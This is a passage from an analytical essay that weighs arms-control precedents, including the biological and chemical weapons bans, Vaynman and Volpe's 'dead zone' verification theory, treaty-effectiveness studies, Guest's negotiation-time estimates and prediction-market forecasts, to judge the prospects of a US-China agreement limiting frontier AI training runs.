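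Convincing evidence of the programme therefore took about 17 years to emerge. In the earlier model of cheating and punishment, with one-year periods, a country gains from cheating if it stays hidden for just seven years.

The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which complied but had no good way to prove it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991 and finding no sign of one.

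In the 1990s governments negotiated a protocol that would have made members declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits, some chosen at random. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits wouldn't catch cheaters but would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. Both parts of this objection were plausible. Weeks later the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from equipment that anyone could buy, and had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said all this was defensive research, but an inspector could hardly have distinguished it from preparation for an attack.

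Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group. According to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from the newsletter CBW Events, most delegations broadly support the draft report. But the group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. In August, the United States also questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

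CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text by the end of that session. The agreed passages on compliance largely list what future discussions of verification might cover. The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's notice *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. If it succeeds, members will get new bodies for scientific advice and technical cooperation, but 54 years after the convention opened for signature, inspections will still be far off.

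CBW Events nevertheless gives the convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons rare. The convention probably deserves some, but many armies considered these weapons slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their own troops, and would have done without them anyway.

### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took much longer to negotiate. Talks began in 1980. Western governments insisted on inspections, which Moscow accepted only in 1987. The convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it.

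Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also visit ordinary chemical plants. The rules are strictest for substances such as sarin that have almost no use except as weapons. They are looser for chemicals with some commercial uses, and loosest for chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene.

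A member can also demand a search of any site in another member's territory at short notice. This power worried armies and companies, so negotiators let the host lock away documents and cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. No member had used the power by 2025.

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of these stocks, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

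The convention has also had serious violations. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept part of its programme secret. International investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the joint UN inquiry that had blamed the Syrian government.

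In March 2018 attackers in England poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with one of the Novichok nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. Less than six months earlier, the OPCW had certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility.

Inspectors under the chemical weapons ban can confirm that a country has destroyed what it declared, but they can easily miss small hidden stocks, and they can't punish anyone. Still, the known violations involve far less material than countries gave up under the ban. Under the biological weapons ban, however, the Soviet Union greatly expanded the programme it had promised to end.

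### What else differed between the two bans

The biological and chemical weapons bans came out of different political circumstances, so the difference in their results may not be due to inspections alone. Soviet leaders rejected almost all foreign inspections in 1972, while Gorbachev accepted them in the chemical talks in 1987, the year he signed the INF Treaty.

Politics can't be the whole explanation, because in the 1990s many of the governments that had accepted chemical weapons inspections failed to agree on inspections for biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to the two industries. By then chemical manufacturing was a mature business with relatively few secrets left to steal, and government inspectors already visited its plants. Chemical companies helped write inspection procedures that protected their trade secrets. Biotechnology companies were developing new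 products quickly, had much more to lose from a leak, and fought inspections.

Chemical and biological weapons also differ in how easily a destroyed stockpile can be replaced. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent for a campaign, so destroying its stockpile removes the threat for some time. But bacteria multiply, and a gram that doubles every hour could in principle become a tonne in 20 hours, given enough tanks and nutrients. Destroying an anthrax stockpile therefore achieves little if someone has kept one vial. A trained AI model is even harder to get rid of once others have copied it.

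The chemical weapons ban included inspections partly because chemical weapons were easier to inspect, so a simple comparison with the biological weapons ban exaggerates how much inspections achieved. The comparison does show that a treaty without inspections can fail badly. The United States and China could probably agree to limit training runs much sooner if they left verification for later. But NIPP warns that one side would comply and the other wouldn't, as happened when the Soviet Union ran Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program, after signing the biological ban.

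### How the survey sorted weapons

Two treaties are too few to show why governments accept inspections of some technologies and refuse them for others. Vaynman and Volpe therefore tried to cover every technology that countries have used as a weapon, or to carry weapons, since the Industrial Revolution. They started from existing lists of military innovations and sensitive technologies, then checked the combined list against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components such as engines, support systems such as railways, and methods of production. That left 24 technologies, from airships to cyber weapons. Five of these changed so much over time that they counted them twice, making 29 cases.

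Vaynman and Volpe scored each case on two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. To judge it, they asked whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship's heavy armour and enormous guns make it easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a factory that makes nerve agent can look just like one that makes pesticide.

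Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. It depends on how many jobs the technology does and how cheaply people can adopt it. Vaynman and Volpe scored military and civilian integration separately. Nuclear technology scores low on both because it makes electricity, bombs and some medical materials, mostly at isolated sites. Aircraft score high on both.

Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, and the same access reveals more about a country's other activities when the technology is widely used. Together, these two properties help explain when the conflict between transparency and secrecy, which blocked many talks between Washington and Moscow, becomes too severe for a deal.

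| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970 and early satellites. Both led to agreements. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft, artillery and modern rifles. All led to some limits, but in 3 cases the victors of a war imposed them. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Three led to agreements. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970. Only biotechnology led to an agreement, the BWC. |

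When a technology was widely used but easy to recognise, countries protected their secrets in two ways. Often they did without inspectors, as in the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which relied on each country's own intelligence because spies and naval attachés could see what shipyards were building. In other agreements, they restricted where or when inspectors could look. The 1953 Korean armistice let inspectors count incoming weapons only at certain ports of entry, and the INF Treaty allowed inspections only for a fixed period.

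### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone". Some invented numbers show why two problems that governments can manage separately may prevent a deal when combined. Suppose inspectors need 20 units of access when military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and 60 when they aren't, and a host can safely give 80 units if a technology has few uses but only 40 if it has many. A deal is then possible for three of the four combinations. It is impossible only when a technology has many uses and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, because inspectors need 60 units and the host can give only 40.

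Anti-satellite weapons are the clearest example. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said they would never use the shuttle as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. By then armies relied on satellites for navigation, targeting and spying, so close inspection would have exposed much more than the banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that such disclosures could "create an unacceptable risk". Two further rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed.

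The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979, so hostility between them doesn't easily explain why they could agree to limit missiles but not anti-satellite weapons.

Missiles were once hard to limit for a similar reason. In 1964, when the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, the Soviet Union was launching spacecraft and testing weapons with the same rockets from the same sites. The United States wanted to inspect both programmes, but the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviets were putting their military missiles in underground silos and building different, larger rockets for space. American intelligence could then tell the two apart, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections.

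Satellites changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and American officials were confident that they could recognise one carrying a nuclear weapon, which helped them accept the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit even though it had no inspections. A few years later satellites had become more versatile and more common, and countries have not agreed on a new limit on weapons in space since.

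### How much the survey proves

Vaynman and Volpe publish their scoring rules and a history of every case, so other researchers can check their judgements. But scoring a technology as "high" or "low" meant weighing several of its features, and someone else could weigh them differently.

Knowing how the negotiations ended may also have affected how Vaynman and Volpe grouped some cases. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology have identical scores, because both have little military use, wide civilian use, and military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe still placed them in different groups, after studying whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in each negotiation. Their reasoning is open and sensible, but it uses the history of the talks to choose the group that is then supposed to explain how the talks went.

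This choice matters because the groups are small. Of the cases that are hard to tell apart, three of the six with narrow use led to agreements, compared with one of the five in the dead zone. If chemical technology joined biotechnology in the dead zone, the figures would be nearly equal, at two of five and two of six. Even with the published grouping, if the four agreements had fallen among these 11 cases at random, at least three would have been in the narrow-use group about 35% of the time.

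The evidence on distinguishability looks much stronger. All 18 cases that are easy to tell apart led to some kind of limit, compared with four of the 11 that are hard to tell apart. But the definition of a limit is broad enough that early military drones count as a success because a group of countries agreed to restrict their export. A technology also counts as a success if one agreement followed many failures, so these figures don't show how likely a particular negotiation is to succeed.

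The lack of a treaty is weak evidence about whether countries can cooperate if nobody tried to negotiate one. Fighters in many wars have mounted machine guns on pickup trucks, which are hard to tell from a farmer's truck, and no treaty limits them. Vaynman and Volpe count this as strong support for their theory. But they treat early rifles and hypersonic vehicles as neutral cases because, they say, governments had other reasons not to want limits. Armed pickup trucks seem neutral for the same reason, which would leave four cases in the dead zone.

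The survey also deliberately sets aside other causes, such as the balance of power and domestic politics. These may explain part of the record on anti-satellite weapons. Reagan wanted to build missile defences in space, which a ban could have hindered, so the difficulty of verification may have been a convenient reason to refuse one.

The histories of missiles and satellites are therefore better evidence than the counts. In both, the same two rivals found the technology easier to limit when its uses were easier to tell apart. Relations between the rivals changed too, but American intelligence reports and negotiating records from the time show officials worrying about the problem the theory describes.

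### AI software and training clusters

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to meet "insurmountable challenges". They argue that military and civilian systems will probably look alike, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so an inspector would need access to that code. But since armies and companies will use AI for almost everything, even limited access could expose other weapons or commercial products.

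This is convincing for AI software. A model that schedules deliveries for a supermarket could also schedule supplies for an army, and its owner could switch it from one job to the other in an afternoon. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that other experts can check. Nobody has a comparable test for what an AI system will do. They think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest that governments begin with confidence-building measures.

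The target agreement is about large training runs, however. The survey's appendix seems to put the clusters they need in the dead zone too. It lists semiconductors and high-performance computers among the technologies the survey excludes, and scores both as highly integrated and as having military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. But those scores concern whether an army or a company is using a chip. An agreement could ban every training run above a certain size, whoever carries it out, just as the 1963 test ban covered peaceful nuclear explosions as well as weapons tests. Inspectors would then only have to establish how big a run was, which is much easier than establishing what the model is for.

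Governments could verify a ban on all large training runs more easily than a ban on military AI alone, but they would have less reason to want it, because it would take revenue and useful technology away from everyone. The narrower ban would leave companies free to develop their products.

What matters for the AI agreement is therefore how easily inspectors can tell forbidden activity from permitted activity. The answer depends on what exactly the agreement limits:

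| What the agreement limits | Telling forbidden from permitted | What inspections would expose | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military uses of AI software | Very hard | Military plans and commercial products | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons, with no agreement |
| Construction of large training clusters | Fairly easy from outside | Little, because few inspectors need to enter | The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 |
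| Training runs on clusters that also serve customers | Hard without access | The work of all the other customers | Anti-satellite weapons, unless monitoring improves |
| Training runs at separate, declared sites | Hard without access | Mainly how the developer trains its models | Nuclear safeguards |

A limit on building computing clusters has the best prospects, because satellites can detect large data centres, much as naval attachés could see battleships. Satellite images can't show how powerful the chips inside are, though a building's electricity supply and cooling equipment give a rough idea. Monitoring of the naval treaties had a similar gap, since outsiders could count ships but couldn't weigh them. British officials found that an Italian cruiser was well over its permitted weight only when it came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

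A limit on the use of existing clusters falls in the dead zone, because the same chips do permitted and forbidden work. One change that could move it out is better instruments, which could make the forbidden activity easier to recognise. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Shavit's proposed fingerprints of training runs could do a similar job for chips, if they work against a government that wants to cheat.

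The other change would be to move large training runs to separate, declared sites used for nothing else. Inspectors there would learn much less about the rest of the economy or the armed forces, just as IAEA inspectors learn little about a country's tanks from inspecting its reactors. They could still learn valuable secrets about how a company trains its models. The parties would also have to check that nobody was running large training jobs in ordinary data centres, so separate sites would only reduce the problem.

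The survey is a good reason to expect an agreement restricting military AI software to fail. But it suggests that verification wouldn't be the main obstacle to a limit on new clusters, and that the outcome would depend mostly on whether Washington and Beijing wanted such a limit.

Clusters may not stay easy to recognise. If developers learn to spread large training runs across many ordinary data centres, a limit on training could become as hard to verify as a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit during the few years when satellites were still simple and rare, which is some reason not to delay an agreement on AI.

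### Limiting what AI does, and treating it like a disease

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what countries do with them instead of what they possess. The Geneva Protocol did this for poison gas, since a gas attack is far easier to detect than a hidden stockpile. The Shenzhen understanding about human involvement in military decisions is also a rule about conduct, although outsiders would struggle to check it.

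They acknowledge that other countries can respond to a violation of such a rule only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but a late response would be little help if a developer lost control of a very capable system, because the harm might be too large to reverse.

In a September 2026 proposal, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) also gives up on limits. Yang argues that people wrongly judge AI diplomacy against the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Unlike nuclear weapons, most AI risks aren't confined to a few states, kept in known places or controlled by a chain of command. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models, Chinese models' share of traffic rose from a small minority in February to a majority in September. Yang wants a real early-warning system for AI, and criticises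 the new incident channel as, for now, little more than an open line between Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng.

The comparison with disease suits harms that could start almost anywhere, such as criminals misusing a published model. A warning system also avoids the dead zone because it bans nothing, so nobody has to tell banned uses from permitted ones. But like the existing incident channel, it wouldn't limit anyone's training runs.

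Countries have struggled to share warnings even about real disease outbreaks. China hid the extent of the SARS outbreak in early 2003, and two years later governments adopted rules requiring a country to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Yet in January 2020 Chinese authorities held back the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus for more than a week. A country that reports an outbreak can expect travel bans and lost trade almost at once, while much of the benefit goes to others. A government that reported a serious AI accident would likewise be telling its main rival about a weakness in its most valuable technology.

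## Success rates and negotiating times across many treaties

People cite each of the precedents discussed so far because they think it resembles AI or because it supports their side. A forecaster who distrusts such choices can start from treaties in general. Governments have concluded more than 250,000 of them, which is enough for statistics. Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, and his colleagues have used this larger group to estimate how often treaties achieve their aims. In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, used parts of it to estimate how long the United States and China would need to negotiate an AI agreement.

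### Do treaties work on average?

In 2022 Hoffman's team published the first attempt to pool the statistical research on what treaties achieve. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that they went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier says the analysis covered 53 treaties.

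The team found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports some surprising results for individual treaties. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a 1947 deal to lower tariffs, was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

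This study covers only treaties that governments had already concluded, so it is not evidence about whether countries would sign a limit on frontier AI. A sceptic could still cite it as evidence that such a limit would achieve nothing, because the limit would be closer to a security treaty than a trade treaty. But an average for a whole field hides exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, which clearly worked even though environmental treaties did badly as a group.

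One strength of the study is that it looks at outcomes instead of compliance. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* explains that many scholars suspect states mostly comply with international law because they promise little, and a count of kept promises wouldn't show how little was promised.

### Why security treaties are hard to score

The study can't include many security treaties. Its 53 treaties average about nine for each of the six fields, and the team considered only treaties with more than two parties. That excludes SALT I, New START and the other bilateral agreements between Washington and Moscow, which are the closest in form to a deal between Washington and Beijing. The team's original plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, gives environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of fields to compare, and doesn't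 mention security.

The measure of success also puts security treaties at a disadvantage. The studies measured different things, such as trade flows and human rights ratings, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A result usually counts as statistically significant if Z is above about 2. Z therefore depends on both the size of an effect and how precisely researchers can measure it.

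Suppose a trade treaty raises trade by 5%, and thousands of yearly trade figures let researchers measure this with a standard error of 1%, so Z is 5. Now suppose a weapons treaty halves the chance that a country starts a bomb programme. Six of 60 countries outside the treaty start one, compared with three of 60 similar members. The difference is 5 percentage points, but with so few cases its standard error is about 4.8 points, so Z is about 1. The weapons treaty may have prevented three bomb programmes, but a statistician would report no significant effect.

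Combining many studies doesn't help much if they all count the same few bomb programmes. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that governments keep these programmes secret, so researchers are often unsure which countries had one and when. It also raises the earlier problem that countries with no interest in a bomb may be the most likely to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These problems weaken studies that find an effect, such as Fuhrmann and Lupu's, as much as those that find none.

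For security treaties, "no measurable effect" mostly means that the effect is unknown. Some of the measured success of trade treaties may likewise come from the quality of trade statistics. But trade treaties are also easier to enforce, because a country that breaks its promises soon faces higher tariffs from the partners it cheated.

### Sanctions, small groups and the day of signing

Hoffman's team also tested which features make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Of four kinds of mechanism, only enforcement through penalties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

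This discouraging result may not apply to an AI agreement that relies on inspections, because the test pooled five very different fields. In a human rights treaty, oversight often means a committee that reads governments' own reports, which has little in common with inspectors outside a missile factory.

The enforcement result is also weaker than it appears. With four tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%, even if none of the mechanisms has any effect. Governments may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the apparent effect of penalties would be due to that intention.

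Poirier describes enforcement as a specific consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority imposes. No court can make the United States or China stop a training run. Under the unanimity rule in the draft that MIRI summarises, either country could presumably block a penalty against itself. The real penalty would be the other side racing again. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on the same threat, but Hoffman's study didn't cover them.

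Poirier says that treaties with fewer than about five countries seem to have more impact than those with hundreds, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This is mildly encouraging for a deal between two countries, though two is below the smallest group in the study.

The team found larger effects in studies that measured from signing than in those that measured from ratification, and no effect in those that measured from entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier think this shows that negotiating and signing change governments' behaviour more than the later legal steps do. A simpler explanation is that studies with later starting dates miss earlier changes. If a country cuts its pollution from 100 to 90 when it signs, and the treaty takes effect three years later, a study that starts from the later date will find no change. In either case, most of the benefit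 seems to come early, and AI is developing too fast for countries to wait years for ratification.

### Guest's five classes

Guest considered an agreement much like the target agreement here. The United States and China would ban large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful AI with the wrong goals, verify the ban by inspecting data centres and recording what chips do, and stop exports of AI chips to countries outside the agreement. To estimate how long the negotiations would take, he averaged five reference classes:

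| Class of past agreements | Weight | Mean time (years) | Weight × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
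| Weighted average | | | 4.54 |

The safeguards class has a fifth of the weight but supplies about two-fifths of the total. Guest counted its times from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its agreement on IAEA inspections took effect, and many countries with no interest in a bomb were in no hurry to complete that agreement. For the other classes, he counted from the start of talks or the first written proposal to signature.

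Without the safeguards class, the other weights add up to 80%, so the average becomes

(0.34 + 0.78 + 0.58 + 0.96) / 0.8 ≈ 3.3 years.

The safeguards class may be worth keeping, because an AI agreement would also need countries to let inspectors in, and the class shows how long that can take. But Guest expects an AI agreement to take effect quickly, with a 70% chance that countries have it fully in force, or mostly follow it informally, within six months of signing. If he is right, 3.3 years is the better starting point.

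The average depends much less on the weights than on which classes are included. The means of the four remaining classes lie between 2.9 and 3.9 years, so any weighted average of them does too. Weighting all five of Guest's classes equally gives 4.6 years, almost the same as his figure.

The classes overlap, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The last class is part of the one above it, and both come from the same dataset. Without the safeguards class, that dataset accounts for more than 60% of the weight.

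Negotiating times also vary widely around the averages. New START took about a year to negotiate, START I took nine and the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 13. The choice of starting date can matter just as much. The 1963 test ban took five years counted from the first talks in 1958, but 12 days counted from the start of the final round in Moscow.

### From 4.5 years to four

Guest then moved from the outside view to the inside view. His main adjustment was for fear, since he expects governments frightened of AI to negotiate faster than governments did in most past cases. He made this adjustment smaller because frightened governments might still delay while they learned which safety measures work. He also counted from when alarm about AI spreads instead of from when formal talks begin, which he thinks adds only months. His final estimate was about four years, with a 90% chance that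 the true figure lies between two and eight. Applying the same half-year reduction to 3.3 years would give a little under three.

Fear can speed up a negotiation. The superpowers agreed on the test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But they had already spent years finding out what they disagreed about, and they finished quickly by dropping the hardest part. The United States and China have not begun to negotiate inspections of data centres, so they would have more work to do to identify their disagreements.

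Even three or four years of negotiation is a long time in AI. If algorithms improved as fast as in the earlier example, a limit proposed at the start would allow models 27 to 81 times more demanding by the signing. Negotiators would need to agree on a way to revise the limit, as the ozone negotiators did, rather than on a single number.

### Negotiations that never produced a treaty

All of Guest's negotiating times come from agreements that governments concluded. The talks on the Baruch Plan, anti-satellite weapons and inspections for biological weapons began but never produced a signed agreement, so they can't appear in such data. Leaving them out makes the record look better than it was, and it's impossible to tell from the negotiating times alone by how much.

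To see why, suppose that every year some of the negotiations still under way produce a treaty and others collapse for good. Three invented worlds have very different success rates:

| Treaties each year | Collapses each year | Talks that eventually succeed | Mean time of those that succeed | Signed within four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 83% | 3.3 years | 63% |
| 15% | 15% | 50% | 3.3 years | 38% |
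| 5% | 25% | 17% | 3.3 years | 13% |

In each of the three worlds, 30% of the remaining talks end every year, in success or failure, so the successful ones last an average of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 years. A researcher who saw only the signed treaties could not tell the worlds apart. An average of 3.3 years is therefore compatible with success being likely or rare.

Guest looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements succeed, found nothing suitable, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset. Such a dataset would be hard to build because failed talks leave fewer records and someone would have to decide what counts as a proposal. For example, Gromyko's 1946 plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months might have been a serious offer or just propaganda. The success rate would depend on many such decisions.

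Guest's forecast only partly addresses whether negotiations would succeed, because he assumes that serious talks between the United States and China would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first or AI passed the point where people could still do much about the danger. The nuclear record doesn't support that assumption. American and Soviet negotiators worked on a complete test ban for years and settled for a partial one, and their talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979 ended without an agreement.

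### Sixty per cent of seventy per cent

Guest had no record of success rates to use, so he relied on judgement to estimate the chance that serious negotiations would happen. He gave a 60% chance that the United States and some of its allies would informally agree on what they wanted from China, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow if they did. Multiplying these gives 42%, which he rounded to 40%.

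For the first step, he reasoned that most people would by then recognize the danger, and that a limit on training runs would be a good way to reduce it. But he thought Americans might not trust China to comply, and might not want to give up useful training runs or accept intrusive inspections. For the second step, he thought many of the obstacles would already be resolved, but the two sides could still fail to agree on verification.

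These reasons are sensible, but they don't determine the numbers. If both estimates are 15 percentage points too high, the result is 45% × 55%, or about 25%. If both are 15 points too low, it is 75% × 85%, or about 64%.

The 40% also depends on two conditions. The first is what Guest calls a "risk awareness moment" among policymakers and the public in both countries. He defines this as a point after which concern about extreme risks from AI is so high that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The second is that people worried about the long-term dangers of AI push hard for the agreement. He had in mind 20 to 30 people working on it, out of a field of about 100 at the time.

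The estimate depends heavily on the first condition. Someone who thinks it has only a 50% chance of being met would put the chance of serious talks by this route at 20%, before considering whether the talks succeed. It is also hard to tell when the condition has been met, because nobody can be sure that extreme measures have become possible until a government seriously considers taking one.

### Has the moment come?

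Leaders were more worried about AI in September 2026 than when Guest wrote. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting. But Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely and saw a chance only for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers.

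That was a good forecast. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the summit produced only the dialogue and the channel. Guest had given a 40% chance to serious negotiations on limiting training runs, and these talks don't qualify. Trump also skipped Guest's first step by going directly to Xi without first settling a common position with American allies. Guest thought there was about a 50% chance that starting with the allies was the easiest route, and a 30% chance that a purely bilateral approach was.

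If we generously assume that September 2026 was the moment Guest described and that both of his conditions held, his numbers imply a 40% chance of serious talks and a roughly even chance that those talks finish within four years. The chance of a signed agreement by September 2030 is then about 20%, or 10% if half of all serious talks collapse.

In 2023, another forecaster used Guest's four-year figure to estimate a 40% or higher chance that an agreement could arrive in time to be useful. Most of the inputs were again personal estimates, including a 20 to 40% chance that AI would improve so much that controls on chips became pointless. Combining two forecasts of this kind gives a more complete answer without making it better tested.

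### What prediction sites have asked

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has asked about an AI treaty in two slightly different ways. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires that both countries "be party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development". The other question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, only requires that the treaty be "signed by the US and China".

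| Wording and date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be party to", October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| "Signed by", January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| "Be party to", July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |

Some gap between the two versions makes sense, because a president can sign a treaty that the Senate never approves, as with Kyoto and SALT II, and the United States then doesn't become a party. But the gap is very large. The forecast chance of being party to a treaty by 2035 was only about half the chance of signing one, based on the January 2025 forecasts for one version and those Metaculus users made three months earlier for the other. Only about twenty people answered each version, so part of the difference may reflect who took part.

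Both questions are broader than the target agreement because a worldwide treaty that made companies report their training runs might count, even if it limited nothing. They are also narrower, since an informal deal between Trump and Xi to cap training runs might be excluded for not being a treaty. Guest thought it at least 40% likely that his kind of agreement would begin as something less formal.

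The forecasts are also old. The most recent dates from August 2025, a year before company heads called for a slowdown and Trump and Xi began their talks on AI. It appears on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page that collects related questions, and gives a 16% chance by 2030 and 25% by 2035.

Traders on a play-money prediction market gave a 23% chance to a much stricter outcome. The market resolves yes if, before 2034, there is "a formal, publicly announced international agreement or coordinated policy" that halts the training or release of frontier AI beyond some threshold and has serious enforcement. Metaculus users gave about the same chance to any treaty that requires at least monitoring of AI by 2035. The market can count coordinated national policies as well as treaties, which explains some of the traders' optimism. Even so, a moratorium with enforcement should be considerably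 less likely than a treaty that only requires monitoring, so at least one of these small groups is probably far wrong.

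## Which comparisons carry weight

A forecaster has to decide how much each individual precedent should count, because neither general treaty statistics nor prediction sites give a reliable estimate of the chance of an AI agreement. The table compares the main precedents with the target agreement. A feature is marked "good" if it made agreement easier and "poor" if it made agreement harder.

| Attempt | Parties | Verifiability | Payoff timing | Chokepoint | Signed | Kept | Effective |
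|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Good | Poor | Poor | Mixed | No | – | – |
| Atmospheric test ban, 1963 | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Yes | Yes | Against fallout, not the arms race |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Poor | Mixed | Good | Good | Yes, with a few holdouts | Mostly | Partly |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Yes | No | Unclear |
| US-Soviet missile limits, 1972–2010 | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
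| Ozone, 1987 | Mixed | Good | Poor | Good | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Yes | Mostly | Largely |
| Climate, 1997 and 2015 | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Often without the United States | Partly | A little |
| Limit on frontier AI | Good | Mixed | Poor | Good for now | ? | ? | ? |

These ratings are judgements, and an informed reader could disagree with several. Ozone gets "poor" for payoff timing because most of the deaths the treaty was meant to prevent were decades away. The Baruch Plan gets "mixed" for its chokepoint because American officials thought uranium was scarcer than it was.

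Verifiability seems to go with compliance. The only signed agreement rated poor on verifiability is the biological weapons ban, which the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale. Payoff timing has some connection with signing. All five attempts with good or mixed timing led to agreements, while results varied widely among the three with poor timing. The number of parties shows no clear pattern. The Baruch Plan needed only two countries and failed, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed dozens and has mostly held.

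### Two rules that fit every case

Four features, each with three possible ratings, make 81 combinations. The eight precedents cover only seven of these, and none has the same combination as AI. Many different explanations can therefore fit all eight precedents.

One possible explanation is that an attempt fails to bind its necessary parties only when its payoff timing is poor and it lacks a firm chokepoint. This rule fits all eight cases. Climate and the Baruch Plan had both problems, while ozone had poor timing but a chokepoint in its few producers. AI has poor timing and a strong chokepoint, so under this rule, countries would sign.

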